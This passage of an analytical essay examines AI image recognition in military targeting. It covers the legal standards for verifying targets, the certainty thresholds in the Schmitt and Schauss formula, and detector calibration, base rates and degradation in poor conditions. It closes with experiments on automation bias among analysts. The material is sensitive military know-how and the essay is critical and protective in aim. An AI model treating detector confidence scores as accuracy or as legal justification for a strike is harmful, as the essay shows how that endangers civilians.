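Lawyers then judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not by what emerged later. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. The US manual refers to "good faith", and lawyers disagree about whether a belief must be reasonable as well as sincere to meet that standard. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that the reasonable-commander standard leaves officers wide discretion, whereas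 software needs precise parameters. Somebody has to choose the score above which the network draws a box around an object, and that choice sets a numerical threshold for a judgement that the law leaves open.

Commanders rarely see a target themselves and rely on an analyst's account of it, so whether they can reasonably believe it is military depends largely on the quality of the intelligence. A photograph captures one moment and does not show the inside of a building. Even a good one may not be enough to tell a missile support vehicle from a large civilian van. A different kind of evidence, such as radar emissions from the same coordinates, will usually help more than another photograph.

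The wording of intelligence reports can mislead commanders. US standards distinguish how likely something is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement, but analysts sometimes mix the two. The standards also allow "likely" and "probable" to mean a chance as low as 55 per cent, so a commander who hears that a truck is probably a launcher may assume the odds are much higher.

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US strike cell told the approving officer it was "beyond reasonably certain" that a car matched the threat it had been tracking. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that one cause was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits existing beliefs. Before approving a strike, a commander can ask what else the vehicle might be and what evidence would show it.

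Intelligence staff answer the questions that commanders rank highest, which rarely concern the civilians around a target. If nobody has looked for a family in the farmhouse, the lack of any mention of one in the file does not show that the house is empty.

### How certain an attacker must be

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. Under the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attackers must seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many military lawyers reject this as unrealistic. Sari compares national standards, which differ considerably. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation.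 Its ground forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had to be reasonably certain of a target, but Schmitt and Schauss regard that as a policy rather than evidence of a legal minimum.

Schmitt and Schauss argue that no single threshold exists. In their view, the certainty an attacker needs depends on what is at stake, and an attack becomes lawful when

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm).

V(effect) is the military value of what the attacker hopes to achieve, and V(harm) is the value of the civilian life or property that a mistake would destroy. P(effect) is the probability that the identification is correct, multiplied by the probability that the weapon destroys the object and by the strength of the link between the object's destruction and the wider effect. P(harm) is the probability that the identification is wrong, multiplied by the probability of destruction.

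Suppose that the weapon is as likely to destroy a lorry as a launcher, and that destroying the launcher would achieve the whole effect. The probability of a correct identification must then exceed V(harm) ÷ (V(harm) + V(effect)). If the two values are equal, this threshold is 50 per cent. If the effect is worth a third as much as the harm, the threshold is 75 per cent, and if it is worth nine times as much, the threshold is 10 per cent.

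Schmitt and Schauss intend the formula as a way of thinking and warn against applying it mechanically. They also accept that speculation alone is never enough. Their best argument is that the formula resembles the rule of proportionality, which already allows more civilian harm for a greater military advantage. It also fits the ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which makes the standard of doubt depend partly on urgency and on the harm a mistake would cause. Sari agrees that the search for a fixed threshold is misguided.

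The comparison with proportionality is also the weak point, because proportionality concerns harm to bystanders when the target is lawful. An attacker may never aim at a civilian lorry, however great the military advantage, so it is not obvious why a great advantage should excuse attacking a lorry that has a 90 per cent chance of being civilian.

The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, proposes a firmer minimum. An attacker must reasonably believe that a person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must be reliable enough to justify any belief, and it must clearly outweigh the evidence against. Above that minimum, the certainty required still varies. A reasonable belief may be enough to attack an insurgent leader if waiting is impossible, while an attack on a minor administrator might require near-certainty. Haque holds that killing an innocent person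 is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one, so the standard rises quickly as the target's value falls.

Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, borrows several levels of proof from American search law. He would require the least evidence for military equipment, more for objects that normally have civilian uses, and still more for civilians who are taking part in the fighting. In image-based targeting this is circular, because the disputed label determines how much evidence is required. If the network mislabels a crane as a launcher, the crane falls into the category that requires the least evidence.

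A sliding scale with no minimum level of certainty has a similar fault. The label "launcher" makes a target look more valuable, which lowers the certainty required to strike it, so a false label weakens the check that should catch it. Haque's approach handles this better, although he developed it for people rather than objects. A minimum also causes little difficulty when staff plan a strike days ahead, since they can usually wait for another image. If a suspected launcher seems about to fire on troops, some may die during the wait, but even then a commander should have to believe that it is a launcher before striking.

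### Where wrong targets enter the process

Most legal writing on decision-support systems focuses on the person who approves the target. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also applies much earlier, and he divides the use of such a system into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Each stage can produce a false positive, meaning that a civilian or civilian object becomes a target. His examples come from a 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* about Lavender and Where's Daddy?, two systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Because the report's accuracy is disputed, he uses it only as an illustration.

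**Legal qualification** means deciding which persons or objects the law allows a force to attack. Officers often decide this for a whole class, so one mistake can expose many civilians to attack. If staff wrongly decided that every fuel tanker in a district was a military objective, software that recognised tankers perfectly would still find only wrong targets. Wolf sees little sign that states use AI for this decision, so the usual precautions apply, chiefly gathering enough evidence about the class and applying the legal definition carefully. If states began to use AI for it, they would have to ask which features the AI relies on and what error rate is acceptable.

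**Classification** means deciding whether a particular person or object belongs to the class. Most of Wolf's precautions concern this stage, and the earliest is the choice of method. If a slower, all-human method produces fewer false positives, choosing it is a possible precaution, and whether the law requires it depends on the military disadvantage of using it. Wolf adds that software is not inherently less accurate than people, so the comparison can also favour software.

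The choice of features matters just as much. Sometimes software can detect what makes a target lawful, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it relies on proxies, features that tend to accompany what makes a target lawful, such as the shape of a truck in an aerial image. A uniform is normally a good proxy for belonging to an army. Membership of a WhatsApp group that includes a known militant, which media reports list among the features Israel used, is a weak proxy, but several weak proxies can be fairly strong together. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person with all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter, and a person with eight has a 70 per cent probability.

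Wolf's first precaution at this point is to find out what share of the flagged objects are not targets. Without that figure, nobody can judge how much a further precaution would help. Halving the errors spares far more civilians when 20% of flagged objects are not targets than when 1% are, so a delay that the law requires for an inaccurate system may not be required for an accurate one. If the error rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, the attacks may be indiscriminate, which no military advantage can justify.

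Somebody must also decide how closely an object has to match. In another of Wolf's examples, a complete match correctly identifies a target 99 per cent of the time, but only half of the real targets match completely. Accepting a 90 per cent match finds more of them but also flags more civilians. Wolf wants the commander to estimate both effects before choosing a threshold. The training data also need checking, because if most of the fighters in the data belong to one ethnic group, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter.

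A reviewer can then catch false positives in two ways. One is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer examines the proposed target and some of the data and judges whether the target looks right. Wolf expects the test's value to depend on the time available, the reviewer's training and working hours, and how easy the system is to understand. The other is to check a feature that the software has not used. Lavender's operators reportedly checked only that the proposed target was a man, which could remove some errors but left every wrongly flagged man on the list. An analyst reviewing the truck could do much better by looking for intercepted radio traffic from a rocket unit, or for evidence that the same vehicle was lifting steel at a building site the week before.

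**Identification and location** matter when time passes between the decision about a target and the attack. The force must find the object again and confirm that it is the same one. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building, and none of the databases they checked had the embassy's correct location. The Where's Daddy? system reportedly alerted operators when a listed person reached home, so a false positive would be an alert when that person was not there. Identifying someone by their phone is riskier than by their face because people lend and sell phones. The precautions resemble those for classification. A force can choose better features, require a closer match or have a person check the result, though each may let some real targets escape.

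Wolf is right to extend the duty of verification to all three stages, although some lawyers discuss it mainly as a question of legal status. Without that extension, a force could study a factory for weeks, bomb from so high that the pilot could not tell it from the factory next door, and still claim to have verified its target.

### How much can people verify before launch?

With Maven, an officer chooses the truck before anyone fires, so people can carry out all four of Sari's tasks. They must continue those tasks after the officer clicks on the box, because another truck may be parked in the same place by the time the missile arrives.

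When an autonomous weapon is launched, nobody has chosen a specific target. The ICRC holds that people must make every legal assessment by launch, covering all the strikes the weapon might carry out within its area and time of operation. Sari argues that this is impossible, because an operator can establish in advance that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but not that a signal the weapon has yet to detect comes from one.

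Sari illustrates the division of labour between operator and machine with two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match its library. The operator settles the legal question before launch, and the machine has the fairly narrow task of finding an individual radar, because the signal defines the category. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets in camera images. Operators normally assign it a particular target, but Sari considers a version that searches by itself for mobile air-defence systems and artillery. This version would compare shapes with ones it had learned, so verification would depend much more on how well an object's appearance indicates its legal status.

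Sari argues that if only people may make legal assessments, every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. Because Article 57 does not reserve verification to people, Sari infers that a machine may do part of it, or in some circumstances all of it. But if people can feasibly verify a target with greater confidence than the machine can, the duty requires them to take part.

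Proportionality raises the same timing problem, since nobody can estimate the danger to a farmhouse before the weapon has found a target beside it. The weapon could send its images back to a person, which takes time, or it could break off the attack whenever it detects possible civilian harm, which greatly limits its use. It could also judge proportionality itself, but Sari considers current AI incapable of that.

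### Do accuracy and explanation settle the matter?

If tests show that the software is better than analysts at telling launchers from lorries, that accuracy counts in law, and on Wolf's reasoning a force might even have to prefer the software. But using it does not by itself satisfy the duty, because Article 57 requires everything feasible, which is a higher standard than doing better than an unaided person. If the software and an analyst together make fewer mistakes than the software alone, and there is time for a review, the analyst must review the software's suggestions. A reviewer who can only reject suggestions cannot add a wrong target to the list, but the review causes delay and the loss of some real targets.

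Recognising launchers accurately also meets only part of the duty. Accuracy is evidence of the truck's type, but not of whether the enemy still controls it or whether the same vehicle is at the coordinates an hour later. The argument from accuracy works best in cases such as missile defence, where the machine can identify its target reliably and a pause for human review would make the response too late.

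An operator checking whether a truck is a launcher may not need to know how the software reached its suggestion. An analyst who sees launch tubes in a clear image and has intercepted orders to the crew has good grounds for calling the truck a launcher, even with no idea why the neural network flagged it. Critics of the software sometimes argue that people cannot verify a suggestion they cannot explain. If that were true, hardly anyone could use a neural network for targeting, since Wolf considers it unrealistic for an operator to retrace how a complex system reached its result, especially under time pressure.

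The objection is much stronger when the operator has no independent evidence. If all they have is a single score for a person, which the system computed from hundreds of weak signs, they can only trust the score or reject it. Image analysts are usually better off because they can look at the object themselves. They still need to know how often the software has been wrong in similar terrain and weather to judge how much weight to give its label.

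## How image recognition errs, and what its confidence score means

The confidence score attached to a yellow box looks like a measure of how often the software is right, but it usually isn't one.

### From picture to box

An aerial picture is often too large for a neural network to process in one piece, so the software cuts it into overlapping tiles. In *AegisBench*, a test of programs that search drone pictures for missing people, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) split each frame of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels into 20 tiles. For each tile, the network returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The software then places the boxes on the full picture. A truck in the overlap between two tiles will have two boxes, so the software keeps the one with the higher score and deletes the other.

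The operator sees only those remaining boxes that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the map shows a box for a truck that scores 0.62 but nothing for one that scores 0.58.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose a threshold for each program using clear pictures and then kept it fixed, as a crew would have to during a mission. The best thresholds ranged from 0.30 for one program to 0.99 for another, so a box with a score of 0.9 would have been shown in the first and hidden in the second. Scores from different programs therefore can't be compared directly, and an analyst who has learned what 0.9 usually means may have to learn it again after a software update.

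### Precision, recall and rare targets

To measure a detector's errors, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box by at least half of the area that the two cover together. The testers can then work out two ratios:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

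If the software is looking for rocket launchers, a true positive is a launcher it flags, a false positive is something else it flags, and a false negative is a launcher it misses. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real launchers, and recall is the share of real launchers the software flags. Lowering the confidence threshold for flagging an object raises recall but usually lowers precision.

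Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all scanned objects that are real targets. Suppose, for illustration, that the software scans 100,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers, and flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of everything else. It then flags 90 launchers and 999 other objects, so its precision is about 8 per cent. A stricter threshold might flag 70 per cent of the launchers and 0.05 per cent of the rest, which would raise precision to about 58 per cent but miss 30 launchers instead of 10.

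| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| Other objects flagged | 999 | about 50 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 58% |

The strict threshold shortens the analyst's queue from 1,089 boxes to about 120, but the system misses 20 more launchers. Roughly four in ten of the remaining boxes are still wrong.

The general formula is

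precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false alarm rate, the share of other objects that the software flags. If a force destroys 90 of the 100 launchers, the strict threshold will flag about 7 of the remaining 10 and still flag about 50 other objects. Precision falls from 58 per cent to about 12 per cent, although nothing in the software has changed. A precision figure from a training range full of armoured vehicles therefore says little about a farming district, and a figure from the first day of a campaign may be badly out of date by the last.

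Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score, a common measure equal to 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It gives precision and recall equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing programs, but a wrongly flagged lorry and a missed launcher need not matter equally to a commander. A rescue team will check dozens of false alarms to find one hiker. A force that may bomb what the software flags needs much higher precision, unless its reviewers reliably remove the false positives, but people are often too ready to accept a wrong suggestion.

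### What a score of 0.9 means

A network first produces a raw number for each possible label. Many networks then apply a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that such scores obey the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to match how often the network is right. In its example, the scores were too close to 0 and 1.

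A detector is calibrated if, at every score level, its confidence scores match the share of its boxes that are correct. Among boxes with a score of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. To calculate the expected calibration error, testers sort predictions into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A value of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 means that scores and results differ by 50 percentage points on average.

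Good calibration does not make a detector useful. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note that a program can be calibrated if it gives every input the base rate. In the example above, it would give all 100,000 objects a score of 0.001, which would not help anyone find a launcher. Even when a useful detector is calibrated, ten of every hundred boxes that score 0.9 are wrong, and the score does not show which ones.

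A detector can also lose its calibration when targets become rarer. Suppose testers calibrate it on pictures in which half of the objects are launchers. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an object is a launcher. In a region where only one object in 1,000 is a launcher, the odds before the detector scores an object are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. If both launchers and other objects look the same there as they did in the test pictures, a score of 0.9 now means odds of 9 to 999, which is a probability of less than 1 per cent.

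Even a perfectly calibrated score would give only the probability that the label is right, not the probability that an attack is lawful. For example, if a truck has a 90 per cent chance of being a launcher, and a launcher in that area has an 80 per cent chance of still being in enemy hands, the chance that the truck is an enemy launcher is 72 per cent. The score also does not account for proportionality, so it would be no lower if a family were asleep in a nearby farmhouse.

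### The published figures for military systems

Public figures on how well military detectors work are few and old. One comes from a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With the second sensor's data, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

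The 90 per cent in the headline is Simpson's description of the program's confidence in its answers, which stayed at that level when most of them were wrong. It is easy to misread as the Air Force's estimate of the program's accuracy. A commander who put it into Schmitt and Schauss's formula could conclude that a strike requiring 75 per cent certainty was lawful, when the program's accuracy was only 25 per cent.

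Simpson blamed the training data. The engineer and former Navy aviator Missy Cummings, whose work Defense One quotes, calls such programs brittle, meaning they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Carmakers can fix this by filming more streets, but an air force cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle and in every season, so developers increasingly add artificial pictures to the training data.

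The best-known figures for Maven come from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that people identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time and the software about 60 per cent, falling to below 30 per cent in snow. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) also attributes a figure below 30 per cent to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, but links it to deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. It mentions snow and dense foliage only as hindrances. The size of the drop is therefore better established than its cause.

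It is also unclear whether "correctly" in these figures means that the software found 60 per cent of the vehicles or that 60 per cent of its boxes were right. The base-rate example shows how much those two percentages can differ. Maven's models have had more than two years of further work since then, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures, so nobody outside it can tell how much the software has improved. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) still describes recognising military vehicles as a considerable challenge, and suggests more military datasets, synthetic images and methods that learn from very few examples.

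### When conditions change

Most recent evidence comes from civilian tests. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran three detectors on two collections of drone pictures, then added simulated smoke, dust, rain, glare, blur, muddy water and darkness. In clear pictures, the detectors found between 75 and 89 per cent of the people. When the pictures were darkened to less than a twentieth of their original light, comparable to a dim dusk, all three found nobody in either collection. Heavy rain hardly affected the detectors on one collection. Glare mainly caused false alarms, which in one case rose from 33 to 655, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 97 to 51 per cent.

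These results are from a small study by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, of Flower Mound High School, who simulated the conditions and used ordinary colour pictures. They also ran one of the detectors on 300 real night photographs, where it found 2 of 759 people, though the city scenes differed from its training pictures in other ways too. Armed forces can use infrared cameras at night, so the figures do not carry over directly to them. Adding darkened pictures to the training data helped only a little. Recall at the darkest level rose from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent, and the detector tested on the real night photographs found 4 people instead of 2.

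As the pictures got worse, most of the remaining boxes stayed on the right person, but other boxes disappeared. An analyst can notice a misplaced box, but a yard where the software has missed three children looks the same on the screen as an empty yard. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that detectors do not predict the probability that a region is unoccupied, so there is no such score to calibrate. Staff who estimate civilian harm should therefore never treat the absence of boxes around a farmhouse as evidence that nobody is there.

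Other tests found smaller losses. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to overhead images. It scored detectors by mean average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and so does not depend on one confidence threshold. One detector's score fell from 70 points to 63 on average, but to 53 when objects appeared larger or smaller than usual, as they do when a drone changes altitude. A buyer who sees only the average would not learn that the software is much weaker at some altitudes.

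Cloud can make image models less accurate and their confidence scores less reliable. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 models that classify whole scenes, a simpler task than finding objects. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent in clear pictures to 34 per cent under moderate simulated cloud and 15 per cent under the heaviest. Almost all the models also became overconfident. Their calibration error averaged less than 0.04 in clear pictures and ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud.

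The usual fix is to divide the network's raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax, which makes the scores less extreme. Engineers choose the constant using labelled pictures, for which they know the right answers. Lehmann and colleagues chose it using clear pictures, as a force would have to if it had no labelled pictures of the new conditions, and it did not solve the problem. Averaging five versions of the final layer did not solve it either. A more elaborate statistical method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it in clear weather. The models' calibration ranking in clear pictures had almost no connection with their ranking under cloud, so a force cannot find the best-calibrated model for cloudy weather by testing in clear weather.

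These findings undermine the obvious safeguard of letting the software handle high scores and sending low scores to a person. Lehmann and colleagues found that under the heaviest cloud, almost every prediction still scored high enough to keep, although about 85 per cent were wrong. A better rule would use information from outside the network. For instance, a drone can measure the light around it, and the system could warn the analyst when the light is too poor for the detector to work.

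Using a detector in a new region causes errors even in good weather, because roads, buildings, vehicles and light differ. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used pictures from New Zealand and Utah, with each pixel covering 12.5 centimetres of ground. Adding artificial pictures in the style of the new region to the training data improved detection scores by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the old region alone. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a detector can lose in a new region. These detectors were looking for ordinary cars, which are far easier to photograph than missile launchers.

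A detector's accuracy also depends on the type of scene. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of vehicle detector on three collections of real pictures, then tested all nine combinations on artificial scenes. All nine scored below average on urban scenes, and seven did so on industrial scenes. The urban results are worrying for targeting because mistakes in cities are likely to endanger the most civilians. Adding a few thousand real pictures of the weak types of scene to the training data raised scores by up to 13 percentage points, though that test also used artificial scenes. Adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures made two of the three detectors worse in most types of scene, so more data may not help unless someone has first found out which data are missing.

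### Small objects, look-alikes and old pictures

A launcher 12 metres long spans 96 pixels when each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, but only 24 when each covers half a metre. At the coarser scale, its tubes may merge into a plain rectangle that could as easily be a crane or a container lorry. Movement blurs the image and makes recognition harder. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's larger pictures, the strongest simulated blur smeared each point across 100 pixels, wider than most of the people in them, and the detectors found almost nobody.

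Objects that look like targets cause false positives even in sharp pictures. Panev and colleagues had two general-purpose AI models mark vehicles in real aerial pictures, and a person then checked each box. The reviewer approved 69 per cent of the boxes in desert around Phoenix and 65 per cent in Miami, but only 48 per cent in industrial Los Angeles, perhaps because tanks, containers and machinery there have outlines like vehicles. The models were small ones from 2025, and the researchers preferred too many boxes to too few, so newer or specialised software may well do better. The comparison still shows that the same models can need far more correction in one place than in another.

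A label that was right when the picture was taken may be wrong by the time an analyst sees it. A launcher may have driven off, or a barracks may have become a clinic, but the score does not fall as the picture ages. Target databases also go out of date, and The Decoder links the strike on the school in Minab to failures in outdated ones. An analyst therefore needs to know when the picture was taken as well as its score, and a recent picture matters most for anything that can move.

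### A correct label on a civilian object

Better software will reduce many of these errors, but even a correct label doesn't show who is using an object or why. This matters less for launchers, which are military equipment, than for objects labelled "truck", "car" or "building". The software could correctly recognise every truck in a district when most of them might be carrying civilian goods.

People make the same mistake without any software. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, US observers watched a man load containers of water into his car and took them for explosives. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that an algorithm trained to spot car bombs may have flagged the car, but Kraus reports that Maven had no part in the strike. Either way, the observers correctly saw that the man was loading containers, and a sharper picture might not have shown what was inside.

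Aid workers are especially easy to misjudge. They often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage. An algorithm that looks for military patterns could flag all of this. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, raised a similar concern about how individuals are identified. She told The Independent that a vision program might look for people who carry weapons, but that carrying a weapon should not be enough to get someone killed.

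Just Security's article argues that military software learns mostly from pictures of combat and lawful targets, and that developers appear to leave out the red cross, red crescent and red crystal or treat them as background. The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers. As a partial remedy, the article proposes that the Pentagon add pass/fail tests, which a system would pass only if it did not recommend strikes where a protected emblem was present. Before using a system, combatant commanders would have to confirm that it had been validated for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their region. The International Committee of the Red Cross would set up a working group to develop training data and common standards.

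The proposal is sensible because emblems are among the few visible features with a direct legal meaning. Software that usually looks for targets would also look for evidence against an attack. The threshold for emblems should be much lower than for launchers, since a false alarm would usually only require an analyst to look again, while a missed emblem could lead to the deaths of an ambulance crew.

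According to the article, enemies may misuse emblems, but such crimes do not permit indiscriminate attacks. Many aid organisations also use their own logos instead of the emblems that the Geneva Conventions protect, so the software would have to learn a long and changing list. Size is another difficulty, since a red cross one metre wide covers only eight pixels in a picture like those from Utah. Paint does not show up in radar images at all. A system that passes the test with large, clean emblems in sunlight could still miss a dusty one at dusk.

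Most civilians, homes, shops and cars carry no emblem, and neither does the farmhouse beside the launcher. If reviewers began to treat "no emblem detected" as a sign that an object was military, the new check would make them less careful about nearly everyone it did not cover.

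## Why people accept wrong suggestions

Militaries rely on image analysts to reject the boxes that software draws around the wrong objects. How many they reject depends on whether they judge each object for themselves or follow the software's suggestion.

### What a review adds

In the earlier base-rate example, the software flagged 90 real launchers and 999 other objects. Suppose an analyst examines all 1,089 boxes and passes 95 per cent of the launchers and 5 per cent of the other objects. This raises precision from about 8 per cent to about 63 per cent. A more trusting analyst might pass 99 per cent of the launchers and 60 per cent of the other objects, which raises precision to only about 13 per cent.

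| | Launchers passed | Other objects passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 999 | about 8% |
| Careful analyst | about 86 | about 50 | about 63% |
| Trusting analyst | about 89 | about 599 | about 13% |

The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the review, the odds that a box is right are 90 to 999. The review multiplies these odds by p ÷ q, where p is the share of launchers that the analyst passes and q is the share of other objects that the analyst passes. The careful analyst multiplies the odds by 19 and the trusting one by 1.65. An analyst who passes everything leaves the odds unchanged, as does one who rejects half of the boxes at random. Being stricter therefore improves precision only if the analyst can tell launchers from other objects.

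The 5 per cent must also hold for objects that the software has already flagged, which are the hardest cases. A crane that looks enough like a launcher to fool the network is more likely than most objects to fool a person. An analyst who would mistake 5 per cent of ordinary objects for launchers might pass 30 per cent of the flagged ones, and precision would then be only about 22 per cent. Trying harder may not help much if the analyst is looking at the same picture as the software. Intercepted radio traffic is less likely to mislead in the same cases.

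### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. It leads people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook something because the machine gave no alert.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people imagined a drone mission. They saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random, half of the time.

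When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the laboratory changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 adults online did so in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's human appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that showed its advice in a text box still changed 65.1 per cent of answers. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the advice was random and its agreement was therefore no evidence that they were right.

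Participants in this experiment could check the robot's suggestions only against their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and it is reasonable to defer to an adviser who seems more capable. An analyst who can replay the video is much better placed to check a suggestion. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets.

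*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task they could check themselves, which was to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, after the participant answered, an AI or a human analyst offered advice that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer.

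People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. That figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so they probably switched much more often when the advice contradicted them. They also switched more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more features. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 per cent of the time after advice from the AI, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right. When told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, people followed a human slightly more often than an AI.

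In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were at least partly visible, the researchers estimated that cadets would switch to a wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, and the civilians in 18.2 per cent.

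The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no clear difference to the cadets.

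Radiologists resemble image analysts more closely, because they also read difficult pictures for a living. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The review warns that the system was simulated and that these figures do not carry over directly to hospitals. Still, the experiment shows that professionals can follow bad advice even with the picture in front of them, and that long experience only partly protects them.

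### Why reviewers stop checking

In both the drone and the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they received any advice. Maven's analysts instead open a frame that already has a box and a label on it, so they may never form an opinion of their own to compare with the label.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given value and adjust it too little. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), a study of how armed forces use aerial pictures, suggests that such pictures can create a false anchor as well as seem to confirm one. An analyst who sees the label "launcher" asks whether anything is wrong with that label instead of asking what the object is. If the object is a blurred crane, the analyst may find no clear reason to reject the label.

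Pictures also draw attention away from other evidence. Krebs describes an experiment in which McGuirl, Sarter and Woods had participants make simulated decisions under pressure, using live aerial images along with spoken and written reports. Nearly all the participants missed important changes that appeared only in the reports. The same thing may have happened before the Kabul strike of August 2021. According to Krebs, after the strike was approved, a report arrived that the suspected bomber would wait until the next day, but the team did not want to lose sight of the car and went ahead.

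Time pressure makes all of this worse. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions, but that AI could turn work that took hours or even days into seconds. A commander could give the time saved to the reviewers. But if 20 people made the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hoped for, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. If four people had to look at each target, they would have 18 seconds each.

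Tired people may also be more confident in their mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats, in which software pointed out possible targets. At times of day when people were alert, the software did not improve their detection or classification. When they were tired, it helped them maintain their detection performance, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A commander who asks a tired analyst how sure they are may therefore get a misleading answer.

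People also miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, such as weapons in airport luggage, because they get used to finding nothing and stop looking sooner. In the example above, more than nine in ten boxes are wrong, so an analyst gets into the habit of rejecting them and may dismiss a real launcher.

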